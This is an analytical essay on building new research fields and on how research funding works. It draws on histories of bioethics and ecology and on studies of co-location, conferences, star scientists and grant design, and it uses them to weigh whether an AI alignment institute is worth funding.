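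American bioethics started at a lucky time. Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) takes its explanation mainly from the historian Robert Baker. The American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience for most of the century, so judges and officials who needed an answer to an ethical question had to ask someone else. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did, and because doctors had not written a textbook, teachers used the one by Beauchamp and Childress. Bioethicists had much less influence in Britain and the Netherlands, where medical societies had kept control of the subject.

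Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks they probably played a major part in the field's success and that it would have grown much more slowly without them, though he says it is hard to be sure. Medical schools would have needed teachers anyway. By 1973, the Kennedy Foundation was already paying for ethics programmes at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin.

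Bioethics supports the case for permanent institutes better than phage research or artificial intelligence does. Ten years of conferences produced no textbook, but two institutes with full-time staff produced the field's main texts within another ten. Neither institute depended on owning a building in those years, though. Georgetown ran one, while the founders of the other, the Hastings Center, followed John D. Rockefeller III's advice that joining a university would be foolish. The field also continued after its early funders left. According to Callahan, none of the large national foundations that had supported the Hastings Center regularly gave grants for bioethics after the 1980s.

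### Ecologists in Santa Barbara

The National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis opened in Santa Barbara, California, in 1995, funded by the US National Science Foundation. Ecologists traditionally spend years studying one lake, forest or reef, so they find it hard to tell which of their results apply elsewhere. At the centre, a working group of perhaps a dozen people who have studied different places combines their existing data. The group stays for several days and usually returns two or three times over the next couple of years. A few postdoctoral researchers and professors on leave stay much longer, and the centre's staff help with data and computing.

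One early group, led by the economist Robert Costanza, tried to put a price on what nature does for people, such as pollinating crops and cleaning water. Its 13 members collected published values for 17 of these services in 16 kinds of environment, multiplied each value per hectare by the number of hectares, and added the results. The total was about $33 trillion a year, nearly twice the output of the world economy. Economists objected that the price of losing one hectare of wetland is a poor guide to the price of losing all of them. The 1997 paper still became one of the best known in ecology. It made "ecosystem services" a popular subject, though ecologists had used the idea for years and Gretchen Daily's book on it came out the same year.

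The sociologists Edward Hackett and John Parker spent years watching groups at the centre. In 2011 Parker and the ecologist Stephanie Hampton reported that groups published more if they met more often in person, and more still if they included someone living at the centre. Collaborations between many universities usually publish less than local ones, but at the centre they published more. The link between meeting and publishing may partly run the other way, since a group that is making progress has more reason to meet again.

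The centre changed how ecologists work but didn't start a new field. The National Science Foundation eventually ended its main grant to the centre, which continued with other funding.

### What sociologists say about new fields

In a 1972 article, *Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change*, Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins compared several groups of scientists who had changed their disciplines. The groups were small and close, and each had a recognised intellectual leader, an organiser, a place that served as its centre, and a short period of intense activity. Mullins also wrote a history of the phage group, which began as a few people with a shared idea who wrote to one another and met in the summer. Clusters of teachers and students then formed at several universities, and the field finally became an ordinary specialty with its own jobs. On this account, a young field needs a centre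 for some years, but perhaps not permanently.

Scott Frickel and Neil Gross argued in 2005 that new fields resemble political movements, because both have to organise against resistance. Such a movement is more likely to start when respected people are unhappy with the mainstream. It then needs jobs, money, places to recruit, and a way of presenting its ideas that makes sense to outsiders. Cyberneticians had respected leaders and a place to meet, but they were short of jobs and could not agree on what to tell outsiders. Bioethicists had all of these things by the late 1970s. A residential institute can provide a place to recruit and a few jobs, but the rest of the jobs have to come from universities, companies or governments.

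Parker and Hackett (2012) studied the Resilience Alliance, a group of ecologists and social scientists who research how ecosystems and societies cope with shocks. The members work at different universities and occasionally meet on a remote island. Parker and Hackett think these short, isolated stays built enough trust and excitement for people to propose half-formed ideas. The same closeness made scepticism harder to manage, and they warn that a group can lose its creative atmosphere as it grows. A funder could pay for this kind of retreat by renting a house for a week, without founding a permanent institute. But Parker and Hackett studied only one group, which had already done well.

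### The fields nobody writes about

Muehlhauser's study has the same problem on a larger scale. He wanted lessons for Open Philanthropy, which had begun to fund work on risks from AI. Besides bioethics, he looked more quickly at several other fields. Henry Manne, a law professor, helped to establish the economic analysis of law by running seminars of several weeks for professors and judges. By 1990, 40 per cent of American federal judges had attended one. The Olin Foundation then paid for programmes inside existing law schools. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the subject between 1985 and 1989. The Hartford Foundation spent $451 million on geriatrics, the medicine of old age, in 560 grants up to 2012. Many of these grants paid to train people and set up centres in a specialty that already existed.

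Free-market economists did well with even less of a permanent base. Twenty-six scholars met in 1938, and after the war Friedrich Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society, which holds meetings but has no campus. By the 1980s their ideas dominated economic policy in Britain and the United States. Muehlhauser thinks the main reason may be that rich people and large companies stood to gain from those ideas and paid to spread them. Alignment researchers have some rich supporters too, but slowing down to check that a system is safe can cost an AI company money.

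His main conclusion is that the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, often work. But he chose his cases partly because they resembled the AI risk field of 2016 and partly because good histories of them were available. Historians write more about successful fields, and looking only at successes hides how often the same methods fail. Suppose 100 young fields appear, 90 of them get an institute, and one in five succeeds, with or without an institute. Of the 20 successes, 18 will have had an institute, so anyone who reads only their histories will think an institute is nearly essential.

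The same mistake can also make institutes look less useful than they are. Suppose only 10 of the 100 fields get an institute, and 5 of those succeed, along with 15 of the other 90. Three-quarters of the successful fields had no institute, even though having one tripled a field's chance of success.

Muehlhauser did include two fields that hardly grew, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics is the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that doctors will one day revive them. Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s as a way of building almost anything atom by atom. Supporters of both promoted their ideas to the public before they had done much technical work and were rude about scientists in neighboring fields, who then shut them out. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this mattered, because the fields' basic claims may be wrong, which an institute would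 not have fixed.

Delbrück's later workshops on *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose tall stalks bend towards light, offer a rare comparison with the phage course. He chose the fungus in the early 1950s, when he began to study the senses. From 1965 he organised eight workshops on it over twelve years at Cold Spring Harbor, where he had also led the phage course, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*. Each lasted about two months, far longer than the phage course, and more than 100 people came in all. In 1969 he shared a Nobel Prize with Luria and Hershey for the phage work. Yet *Phycomyces* remained a minor subject. Phages are simple and multiply in half an hour, and geneticists found the fungus much harder to work with. That difference probably mattered more than anything Delbrück did at the workshops.

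Most institutes for advanced study have not founded a field. The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences opened at Stanford in 1954 with money from the Ford Foundation. Thomas Kuhn worked out his idea of scientific paradigms there, but the centre is better known for its fellows' books than for any new subject. So are the National Humanities Center in North Carolina and the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin. A network of university-based institutes for advanced study has had more than thirty members since it began in 2010, and for most of them it would be hard to name a field that started there.

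General residential institutes mostly invite scholars from different subjects to spend a year writing. Few set out to start a field, so they have not exactly failed if they didn't start one. An alignment institute should be compared with places that did set out to start one, including the Hastings Center, the Santa Fe Institute, von Foerster's laboratory at Illinois, which closed, and the Mental Health Research Institute at the University of Michigan. In the 1960s the Michigan institute was the leading American centre for general systems theory, a close relative of cybernetics. It is still open, but its scientists now study neuroscience.

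## Does working in the same place cause new research?

The economist Robert Solow expected to make his career in statistics and probability models. Then he got the office next to Paul Samuelson's, they talked regularly, and Solow moved towards mainstream economics, in which he later won a Nobel Prize. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) quotes him giving much of the credit to the position of his office. Histories of institutes contain many such stories, but nobody can know what Solow would have done in a different office. To find the effect of co-location (working in the same building or on the same site), economists look for cases where something other than the researchers' own wishes decided who worked beside whom.

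### Why accidents are useful

Researchers who work near each other write more papers together, but often they are near each other because they already wanted to collaborate, and universities tend to put similar departments side by side. On the Jussieu campus in Paris, which Catalini studied, laboratories in the same building used to be 2.75 times more likely to collaborate than laboratories in different buildings. From 1997, asbestos removal forced laboratories to move, often at short notice and with little say over where they went. During those years the advantage of sharing a building shrank to 14 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. New neighbours may have needed more time to start collaborating, but much of the original advantage probably came from the choice of who shared the buildings, the same selection effect that makes an institute's members look good.

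Economists call an event like the asbestos removal a natural experiment, because it changes people's circumstances for reasons that have nothing to do with their work. They then compare the people it affected with people it left alone. Suppose 4 in every 1,000 pairs of laboratories write a paper together in a normal year, and this rises to 12 among pairs who become neighbours after a move. If it also rises to 6 among pairs who stayed apart, because the whole university is publishing more, economists would attribute 6 of the 8 additional pairs to the move. Assigning offices by lottery would be better still, but few scientists will agree to that.

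### New neighbours in Paris

The Jussieu campus is a grid of towers joined by corridor buildings. Catalini counted two laboratories as neighbours if they shared a tower or a corridor building. He matched each laboratory's location in each year to 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. The moves made 383 pairs of laboratories neighbours and separated 248 pairs.

Becoming neighbours made two laboratories 3.5 times more likely to write a paper together in a given year. But only 0.4 per cent of all pairs wrote together in an average year, and becoming neighbours added about 1.5 percentage points. The increase took at least two years to appear, no doubt partly because papers take a long time to write and publish. Collaboration had not risen before the move, which suggests that laboratories had not arranged to be put next to their future partners.

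Most of the effect came from laboratories that had been working on different things. Catalini compared the keywords and references in the earlier papers of each pair of laboratories. Moving together led to more joint papers when the two had little in common, but made no clear difference when they had a lot in common, presumably because those scientists already read the same journals and met at the same conferences. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than for the main result, because the comparison splits an already small number of collaborations.

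If Catalini is right, putting alignment researchers in one building might lead to less new research than the founders hope, because people who came through the same few fellowships and read the same forum probably already know about each other's work. Including some economists or complexity theorists might lead to more.

Catalini also looked at what happened when neighbouring laboratories were separated. After a slight dip around the time of the move, they wrote papers together at about the same rate as before. The main exception was pairs that worked on similar topics, whose collaboration seems to have fallen. Five years or more after becoming neighbours, laboratories were 20 per cent more alike in the references they cited, excluding their joint papers, but this overlap gradually shrank after a separation.

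The quality of joint work changed too. Among pairs that collaborated, neighbours were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter, and separation had the opposite effect. There were hints that neighbours also produced more papers in the least-cited quarter. Catalini's explanation is that having a colleague just downstairs makes it easier both to try out a weak idea and to put extra hours into a good one. He could not see abandoned projects, so neighbours may have started many more weak ones than they published.

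While a laboratory was away from its original home, the share of its on-campus partners who came from other laboratories fell by about 2 percentage points. Work with neighbours increased, but work with laboratories further away fell by more than twice as much. Catalini thinks the moves gave many scientists neighbours they would not have chosen, and he calls co-location an expensive way to help people find each other.

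### Ninety minutes at Harvard

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, reports an experiment run with Harvard Medical School, which was offering $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three identical evenings in early 2012. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 attendees to rooms, with four rooms each night. In each room, half the people stood beside posters of their ideas for 45 minutes while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details from all three nights, so people in different rooms could still find each other.

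Among pairs who came on the same night, 0.28 per cent of those who shared a room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16 per cent of those who sat in different rooms, an increase of 75 per cent. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, when about 11 would have done so anyway. That difference of about eight pairs is only just distinguishable from luck. About two-thirds of the applications included only one person who had been at the evenings, so most applicants found their partners elsewhere.

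Sharing a room helped most when two people worked in the same clinical area, which seems to contradict the findings from Paris. For *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) gave the participants badges that recorded who talked to whom, and followed their publications for six years. Pairs who talked and had some interests in common wrote 1.2 more papers together, though so few pairs write together that this average probably depends on a handful of productive ones. Pairs from the same field wrote fewer papers together after talking and cited each other much less, perhaps because they saw each other as competitors. Lane and colleagues also found that a lot of shared knowledge mattered more for quick collaborations than for slow ones, which may explain the difference from Paris. In ninety minutes it is easier to agree on a project with someone who already uses the same vocabulary,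 while the Paris laboratories had years to learn each other's.

More time together does not guarantee more collaboration. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* tested week-long "Innovation Labs" for early-career medical scientists. Teams from several disciplines formed quickly, and participants liked the week and later reported writing more grant proposals than the control group. But their networks of collaborators did not end up larger, which was one of the trial's main aims. The researchers suspect that new teams need money to keep going once everyone is back home, whereas at Harvard there was a grant to apply for within weeks.

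### A conference that never happened

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. *Lost in the Storm*, by Campos, Leon and McQuillin, uses the programme, which was already public, to identify who would have been there. It compares these people with participants in the 2009 to 2011 meetings, and with those at political science's other large conference, held in the American Midwest every April. The data cover 17,467 academics.

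Normally about 16 per cent of participants go on to write a paper with another participant, not counting the co-authors of the paper they present at the conference. The cancellation cut this by 2.4 percentage points, a fall of about 16 per cent. In the raw figures, the discipline lost 76 pairs of co-authors, out of nearly nine million possible pairs. The fall was clear only for people at different universities, as colleagues at the same university didn't need a conference to meet.

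The cancellation roughly halved the chance of finding a co-author among people presenting on the same broad theme, and most of the lost collaborations would have been between such people. It had no detectable effect on collaboration between people due to speak in the same session, who should have lost the most if discussion after talks brought people together. Perhaps they already knew each other, or the useful conversations happen in corridors.

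The people who missed the conference published about as many papers as they would have otherwise, apparently with other co-authors. But when two people from the cancelled programme did publish together, the paper appeared in a journal ranked about five places lower. Campos and colleagues think this is because conferences help people find better-suited partners outside their usual circle. After conferences that did take place, a participant's co-authors were less likely to have written with each other. The researchers also tested whether the benefit came from co-authors improving their papers by meeting at the conference and found no sign of it, though part of that test used only 206 published papers.

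One weakness of the study is that the programme did not show who would have travelled, since co-authors often stay at home. Another is that the storm also cancelled the job interviews held alongside the meeting, although candidates that year found academic posts at the same rate as those the year before and the year after.

A conference also advertises the work people present there. Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the same cancellation to study about 29,000 articles. Presenting an article at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

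Companies seem to learn from meetings as well. In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov used smartphone locations to estimate how often workers from different Silicon Valley firms met, and compared this with citations between those firms. Firms arrange meetings with the people they want to learn from, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit. To correct for this, they used meetings between workers at neighbouring firms in unrelated industries, which show how often people in that spot run into each other for other reasons. They still found substantial benefits. Firms that make similar products may have more to gain from a chance conversation than academics, who publish most of what they know.

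### Bombed laboratories and dismissed professors

Meetings affect who works with whom. A funder of an institute also has to decide how to divide its money between people and buildings. The best evidence on that choice comes from Germany. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared university departments that lost scientists under the Nazis with departments that lost buildings in the Second World War.

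In April 1933 the new government passed a law that removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012), an early draft, reports that by 1940 German and Austrian universities had dismissed about 15 per cent of their physicists, 14 per cent of their chemists and 19 per cent of their mathematicians. The dismissed mathematicians had received 61 per cent of the citations in their subject. The losses were very uneven. Heidelberg lost 60 per cent of its mathematicians and almost 10 per cent of its chemists, but no physicists. Bombing was also uneven, and because British crews flew mostly at night and often aimed at whole city centres, the damage to a science building had little to do with the research inside it.

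Waldinger recorded every scientist in these three subjects at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. A department that lost 10 per cent of its scientists produced 0.2 standard deviations less research in the short run. A standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ from the average, and that drop would move a mid-ranked department from about 50th to about 58th in a ranking of 100. A department that lost 10 per cent of its buildings produced 0.05 standard deviations less research, which would move a mid-ranked department only to about 52nd.

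Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, and by 1970 they may have been slightly ahead, perhaps because they had new laboratories. The departments that had lost people were still behind in 1980. In the draft, Waldinger estimated that by 1980 the dismissals had reduced the affected departments' output in leading journals by about 9,600 papers, or a third, and that bombing had reduced output by about 1,000 papers, or 6 per cent.

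Losing a scientist in the top 5 per cent did far more harm than losing an average one, lowering a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. This was mainly because departments that had lost their best people then hired weaker ones, who made the place less attractive. For an institute with permanent posts, this suggests that the first few appointments may still matter after those people have retired. It also means that a poor start would be hard to undo.

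The German evidence does not show that a research group can do without a building. The bombed departments still existed, their members still had colleagues to work with, and the country rebuilt its universities. Waldinger measured what happens when a group loses its rooms for a few years, which is different from never sharing any. The safer lesson is that money can replace a building more easily than it can replace a group of good scientists, which is a reason to hire people before building anything.

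### Do good neighbours make a scientist more productive?

Some of the scientists who stayed in Germany had lost most of their brilliant colleagues, while others had lost none. If talking to brilliant colleagues every day makes people more productive, the first group should have published less. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), Waldinger checked this for physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no effect. He also found none when he counted only colleagues in the same specialty as peers, such as the other theoretical physicists in a department. In the published version (2012), he reports that even very high-quality scientists made no difference to the output of the people around them.

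By contrast, losing a co-author from the previous four years cut a scientist's output by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. Many of these co-authors were at other universities. Waldinger points out that German scientists of the time wrote to each other constantly and travelled to conferences, so they did not depend on nearby colleagues.

This is compatible with his finding that departments suffered for decades, because a department's output can fall when it fills its empty posts with weaker people, even if those who stayed work as well as before. Together, the two findings suggest that a star's main value to a department is in attracting other good people.

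In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger reports that the quality of local professors did matter a great deal for doctoral students, who did not yet have contacts at other universities. This is the best evidence here that experienced researchers pass on judgement in person. It also suggests that an institute of established researchers, which is roughly what Resolution plans to be, would leave out the people who gain most from being there.

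The result on professors calls for caution because it covers only five years after the dismissals and counts publications in three mature subjects. Neighbours might change what scientists work on without changing how much they publish, which is roughly what happened in Paris and after the cancelled conference.

### When a star dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) uses the sudden deaths of 112 eminent American life scientists, all still active, as another natural experiment. These scientists had worked with an average of 47 medical school colleagues each. The economists matched the colleagues with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors had not died, and compared the two groups' publications before and after the deaths.

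The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. Recent and frequent collaborators did not fare much worse than the rest, so the loss of a team member does not fully explain the fall. The star's connections to the main funding agency also made little difference. The fall was largest among people who worked on topics close to the star's, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that a shared subject mattered more than physical or social closeness. They think the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

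*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin) examined the subfields of 452 star life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the number of papers by the stars' collaborators fell sharply, but the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. These additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many came from scientists who had not worked in the subfield before.

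This complicates the advice to hire stars. In Germany they drew good scientists to their departments, but in American medicine their presence seems to have kept outsiders away from their subjects. Scientists may want to work alongside a star but avoid competing with one. In a small field like alignment, one institute with a few eminent permanent professors risks strengthening its own approaches while discouraging people who would have tried others.

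### Working at a distance

If people can work together as well from different cities as in one place, an institute needs to bring them together only occasionally, or perhaps not at all. The best-known study of this is *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, *Nature*, 2023). It covered 20 million papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century and found that teams spread over several cities were consistently less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place.

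They measured disruption by what later papers cite. If a paper replaces the work it builds on, later authors should cite it without citing its references. The score is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its references, minus the number that cite both, all divided by the number that cite either. If 6 later papers cite only the paper, 2 cite both, and 12 cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2) / 20, or 0.2. A score of 1 means that the paper completely displaced what came before, and −1 means that everyone who cites it also cites its references.

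Lin, Frey and Wu also looked at what each team member did. Members of scattered teams tended to share late-stage technical work, such as analysing data, and were less likely to think up ideas and design the research together. This fits the idea that half-formed thoughts are hard to put in an email. The difference would matter to a field that is still looking for its central questions.

But these are not natural experiments, because teams choose whether to work at a distance. Large projects that collect data in many places would probably be less disruptive even if everybody moved to the same city. Missing data also distorts the disruption measure. Holst and colleagues (2024) showed that a paper with no references in the database gets the highest possible score once anyone cites it, because no later paper can be recorded as citing those references too. Such gaps are common in older records,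 and they explain much of the well-known finding that science as a whole has become less disruptive. They could also inflate the scores of teams in one place, which were more common in the past, unless the comparison is between papers of the same age. *Disrupting Science* (2022), an earlier paper by Frey with Chen and Presidente, found that the disadvantage of scattered teams disappeared after about 2010, as the tools for working remotely improved.

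Brucks and Levav (2022) did run an experiment, though on a much smaller task. They asked pairs of people to think of new uses for a product such as a frisbee, with some pairs in the same room and others on a video call. The pairs on video came up with fewer ideas but were just as good at choosing the best one. The same happened with engineers at a telecommunications company in five countries. Brucks and Levav think people on a video call keep their eyes on the screen, which narrows their attention. A five-minute task is very different from years of research, but the result agrees with Lin, Frey and Wu that coming up with ideas is the stage that suffers when people work apart.

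Other research suggests that people mainly need to have been in the same place once. *Proximity*, an article in the economics of innovation newsletter What's New Under the Sun, describes a study by Head, Li and Minondo of citations between mathematicians. Mathematicians cite people who live nearby more often than people who live far away, but since the early 2000s this has been entirely because they are more likely to know them, for example from having worked in the same department or attended the same graduate school. These connections affected citations most between mathematicians in different specialties.

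Similarly, when an inventor moves to another city, inventors in the old city keep citing the mover's new patents more than inventors elsewhere do, and about 80 per cent of the extra citations come from former colleagues and co-inventors. A study of 126,000 scientific papers found that most co-authors had met while working near each other, even if they later moved apart. These studies are weaker evidence than the moves in Paris because they track people who chose where to live, but they cover much larger distances. The laboratories that Catalini counted as separated were still on the same campus.

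### How long is long enough?

Ninety minutes together was enough to start a few joint grant applications at Harvard, and four days were enough to change who wrote papers with whom in political science. Being neighbours in Paris had no visible effect for at least two years. The pairs may have needed less time together than that, because a project begun in the first month might not have appeared in print until the third year. Catalini did not compare pairs who were neighbours for three months with pairs who were neighbours for five years.

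Nobody seems to have tested the lengths of stay that institutes usually offer. Thematic programmes are longer than any of the experiments but shorter than the time it took for results to appear in Paris. Evidence from those shorter and longer periods makes it reasonable to guess that a few months would be enough for strangers to become collaborators who can then work from home. The evidence for permanent co-location is thinner. It consists mainly of the extra highly cited papers in Paris, which became less common when neighbours separated, and the slow growth in neighbours' shared reading. More shared reading may not help, since people who have read the same things may have fewer ideas to offer each other.

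None of the studies measures the founding of a field. They count papers, grant applications and citations, nearly always in subjects that already had journals, departments and conferences. The closest is the work on star scientists' deaths, which shows newcomers entering an existing subfield. The disruption score also comes close, because it measures whether work replaces what came before, but it applies to single papers, and most fields started with several.

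A study like Catalini's would probably miss the birth of a field even if co-location often helped to cause one. If one new pair of neighbours in 10,000 went on to start a field, the chance of it happening even once among 383 new pairs would be about 4 per cent. The researchers would also have to recognise the new field, and counting papers might not reveal it. The main product of the Princeton year on univalent foundations was a textbook that names no authors, so a study of joint publications would have missed it. Alignment researchers, who post much of their work on forums and company websites, would be at least as hard to track.

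## Do institutes or flexible grants get more from the same money?

Putting researchers in one building can change whom they write papers with, but the same money could pay them, or more people like them, to work where they already are. Economists have studied the terms of grants in detail but have hardly ever studied institutes as an alternative use of the money. The nearest comparison comes from American medical research.

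### Flexible for whom?

People often prefer grants to institutes because grants are flexible. They may mean that the funder can stop paying or spend the money elsewhere, or that the researcher can drop one idea and try another. These two kinds of flexibility often conflict, because researchers are freest to change direction when they have been promised years of funding with few obligations.

| Form of funding | Can the funder stop or redirect the money? | Can the researcher change direction? |
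|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Yes, within a few years | Only a little, because the money is for agreed work |
| Person grant | Yes, but usually not for five years or more | Yes |
| Institute with permanent posts | Hardly, until people retire | Yes |

An institute can keep some of the funder's flexibility by offering fixed terms, as the Santa Fe Institute does, but it still has a building to pay for.

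The R01, the standard project grant in American medicine, usually lasts three to five years. It comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. The reviewers want a detailed plan and early results, so applicants often propose work that is already well advanced. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammals' cells. He got the grant and spent nearly all his effort on the third project anyway. He would have lost his funding if it had failed, but it worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

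Most researchers probably take fewer chances than they would with flexible funding. Fast Grants, which gave money to Covid researchers within days in 2020, surveyed its recipients, and 78 per cent said they would change their research significantly if they could spend their usual funding as they liked.

Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V*, an essay on a science blog, argues that a string of short grants with milestones can do the job of one long grant, because the funder can cut, renew or increase the money as results come in. It acknowledges that researchers may not propose an idea if they doubt they can reach the first milestone, so the funder may have to wait two or three years before asking for one.

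### Grants to people

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) studied the effects of giving scientists more freedom by comparing NIH grant holders with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit that funds biomedical research. Despite its name, the institute leaves its investigators at their own universities. It appoints them for about five years and encourages them to change course when an idea fails. The first review is lenient, and anyone who fails a review gets two more years of money to wind down or find another funder.

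Universities nominate candidates, and the Hughes institute picks people who are already doing very well, so a simple comparison with other scientists would exaggerate the effect of an appointment. The economists started with 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They asked the institute's administrators what they looked for, used the answers to estimate each scientist's chance of an appointment, and gave more weight to prize winners with a higher chance. A prize winner with a 50 per cent chance had a weight of 1, for example, and one with a 20 per cent chance had a weight of 0.25. The economists dropped four investigators who were too outstanding to match with anybody, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of an appointment. Then they compared how much each group's output had changed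 since before the appointments.

The Hughes investigators published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group of prize winners, and 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. If the institute had only picked people who were about to do well, one would expect more successes but not more failures. The investigators' topics also changed more than the prize winners' did. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the terms of the appointments led people to take more risks, though they can't rule out that the selection committee was good at spotting scientists who were about to branch out.

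For a funder with a fixed budget, the main weakness of this evidence is that the Hughes investigators had more money. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants, and warn that the scheme may be hard to expand because it relies on eminent scientists to give detailed feedback. Nintil's *hhmi and nih* points out that the NIH has a similar award, the Director's Pioneer Award, which also goes to a small elite and also seems to produce very good work.

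The investigators met once a year to discuss their work, but otherwise they worked in the same sort of departments as the prize winners. The study therefore tested the effect of funding terms that gave researchers freedom and time, not the effect of a shared building.

The funder also kept some control. The Hughes institute ended about 15 per cent of appointments at the first review and 28 per cent of the remainder at the second, so about six in ten investigators passed both. Investigators with good results were no more likely to pass the first review, but they were more likely to pass the second.

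Patient funding may not suit alignment. The Hughes investigators pulled ahead of the prize winners only four or five years after their appointment. For a funder who expects AI systems to surpass people within three years, such results would come too late. A funder with a longer horizon should be wary of judging a person grant, or an institute, by its first three years.

### Do competitions favour safe ideas?

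An institute with an endowment can give its researchers money every year without making them compete for it. Economists call this block funding. Many governments have moved away from it because they think competition rewards better ideas, while critics of competition argue that reviewers prefer safe ideas.

Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, tested this in Japan, where professors use both kinds of money. They surveyed 1,399 university scientists about how they had paid for a particular paper, and measured how unusual the paper's combinations of cited journals were. For example, if one journal appears in 1 per cent of all the pairs of references in a year's papers and another in 2 per cent, they would appear together by chance in 200 out of every million pairs. If they appear together in only 20, the combination is rare, and a paper with many such combinations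 scores as novel.

On average, projects that got at least a quarter of their money from outside the university were more novel than those that relied on block funding. But this was true only for senior researchers and men. Among assistant professors and women, block-funded work was more novel. The gaps are small compared with the usual differences between papers, and only about 5 per cent of the scientists in the survey were women. The result still held after adjusting for the size of each project's budget.

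Wang and colleagues could not tell for certain whether reviewers rejected unusual ideas from junior researchers or junior researchers became more cautious after winning a grant. Junior researchers were at a disadvantage even in projects that had gone as planned, where the grant could hardly have changed anyone's course. The disadvantage was larger in projects whose plans had changed, so both explanations may be partly right.

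European evidence also suggests that reviewers avoid risk. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) examines the European Research Council, which gives large grants to individual scientists. Applicants with a record of risky work were less likely to win. But early-career applicants who won were more likely to do risky research afterwards than those who lost. For advanced researchers, the grant made no clear difference.

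*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) appears to conflict with this. It asked American academics how hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths would affect their research. They cared much more about the amount of money than about how long it lasted. In their answers, longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among those who already had tenure, and Myers and Tham infer that a long grant and a secure job work best together. People may act differently with a real grant, but the finding supports the case for an institute, which can offer both long funding and a secure job. Few alignment researchers have tenure, so an eight-year grant might not make them bolder if they have no job to return to when it ends.

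These studies suggest that a field of mostly young people needs some funding they can get without having to outcompete established researchers. An institute can provide this if its senior people let junior colleagues spend the money as they wish. In the traditional Japanese system, though, block funding goes to a small group whose full professor may control it.

### One large award or many small ones?

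An institute concentrates money on a small group. In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding*, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) reviewed 92 articles on whether this produces better results. Of the 24 with data on the size of awards and the research that followed, most found constant or falling returns above a certain size. If doubling a grant raised a group's output by 60 per cent, two groups with ordinary grants would produce 25 per cent more than one group with a double grant. The point at which returns start to fall varies by field and country.

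Supporters of concentrated funding say that some work needs a minimum number of people or expensive equipment, that a large award lets a group hire well and change its plans, and that a funder spends less time processing a few large awards than many small ones. Studies of "centres of excellence", where one research group or a cluster of groups receives a large sum, are more favourable to concentration than the rest of the literature. But funders choose these centres because they are already excellent, so selection could explain much of the difference.

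A Japanese study is more relevant than most to the founding of new fields because it looked at new topics as well as the number of papers. The University of Tsukuba reports that spreading life-science money over many researchers did more to produce emerging topics than giving large sums to a few researchers with excellent records. Canada already spreads some of its money this way. Its Discovery Grants support a researcher's long-term programme rather than a short, predefined project, according to *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (2026).

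Centres may still be good at bringing people into a subject. Carter, Lai and Lee (1978) compared NIH centres with ordinary project grants in *A Comparison of Large Grants and Research Project Grants*. The dental research institutes attracted people who would not otherwise have worked on dental problems, and in some centres scientists with doctorates worked with physicians more often than they did on project grants. A young field might value this kind of recruitment and collaboration more than extra papers.

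These studies come overwhelmingly from medicine and the laboratory sciences, where a larger grant buys more staff and equipment. A theorist working on alignment might need only a salary, so extra money would soon stop helping. Someone who trains and tests large models might make no progress on a small grant, because computing costs so much.

### Time spent asking for money

Applying for grants takes researchers' time. In *To Apply or Not to Apply*, von Hippel and von Hippel (2015) surveyed American astronomers and psychologists, who said that an average proposal took its lead researcher 116 hours. If one application in five succeeds, lead researchers spend 580 hours, or more than fourteen working weeks, for each grant won. The survey suggests that success rates below about 20 per cent would lead at least half of active researchers to give up on federal grants.

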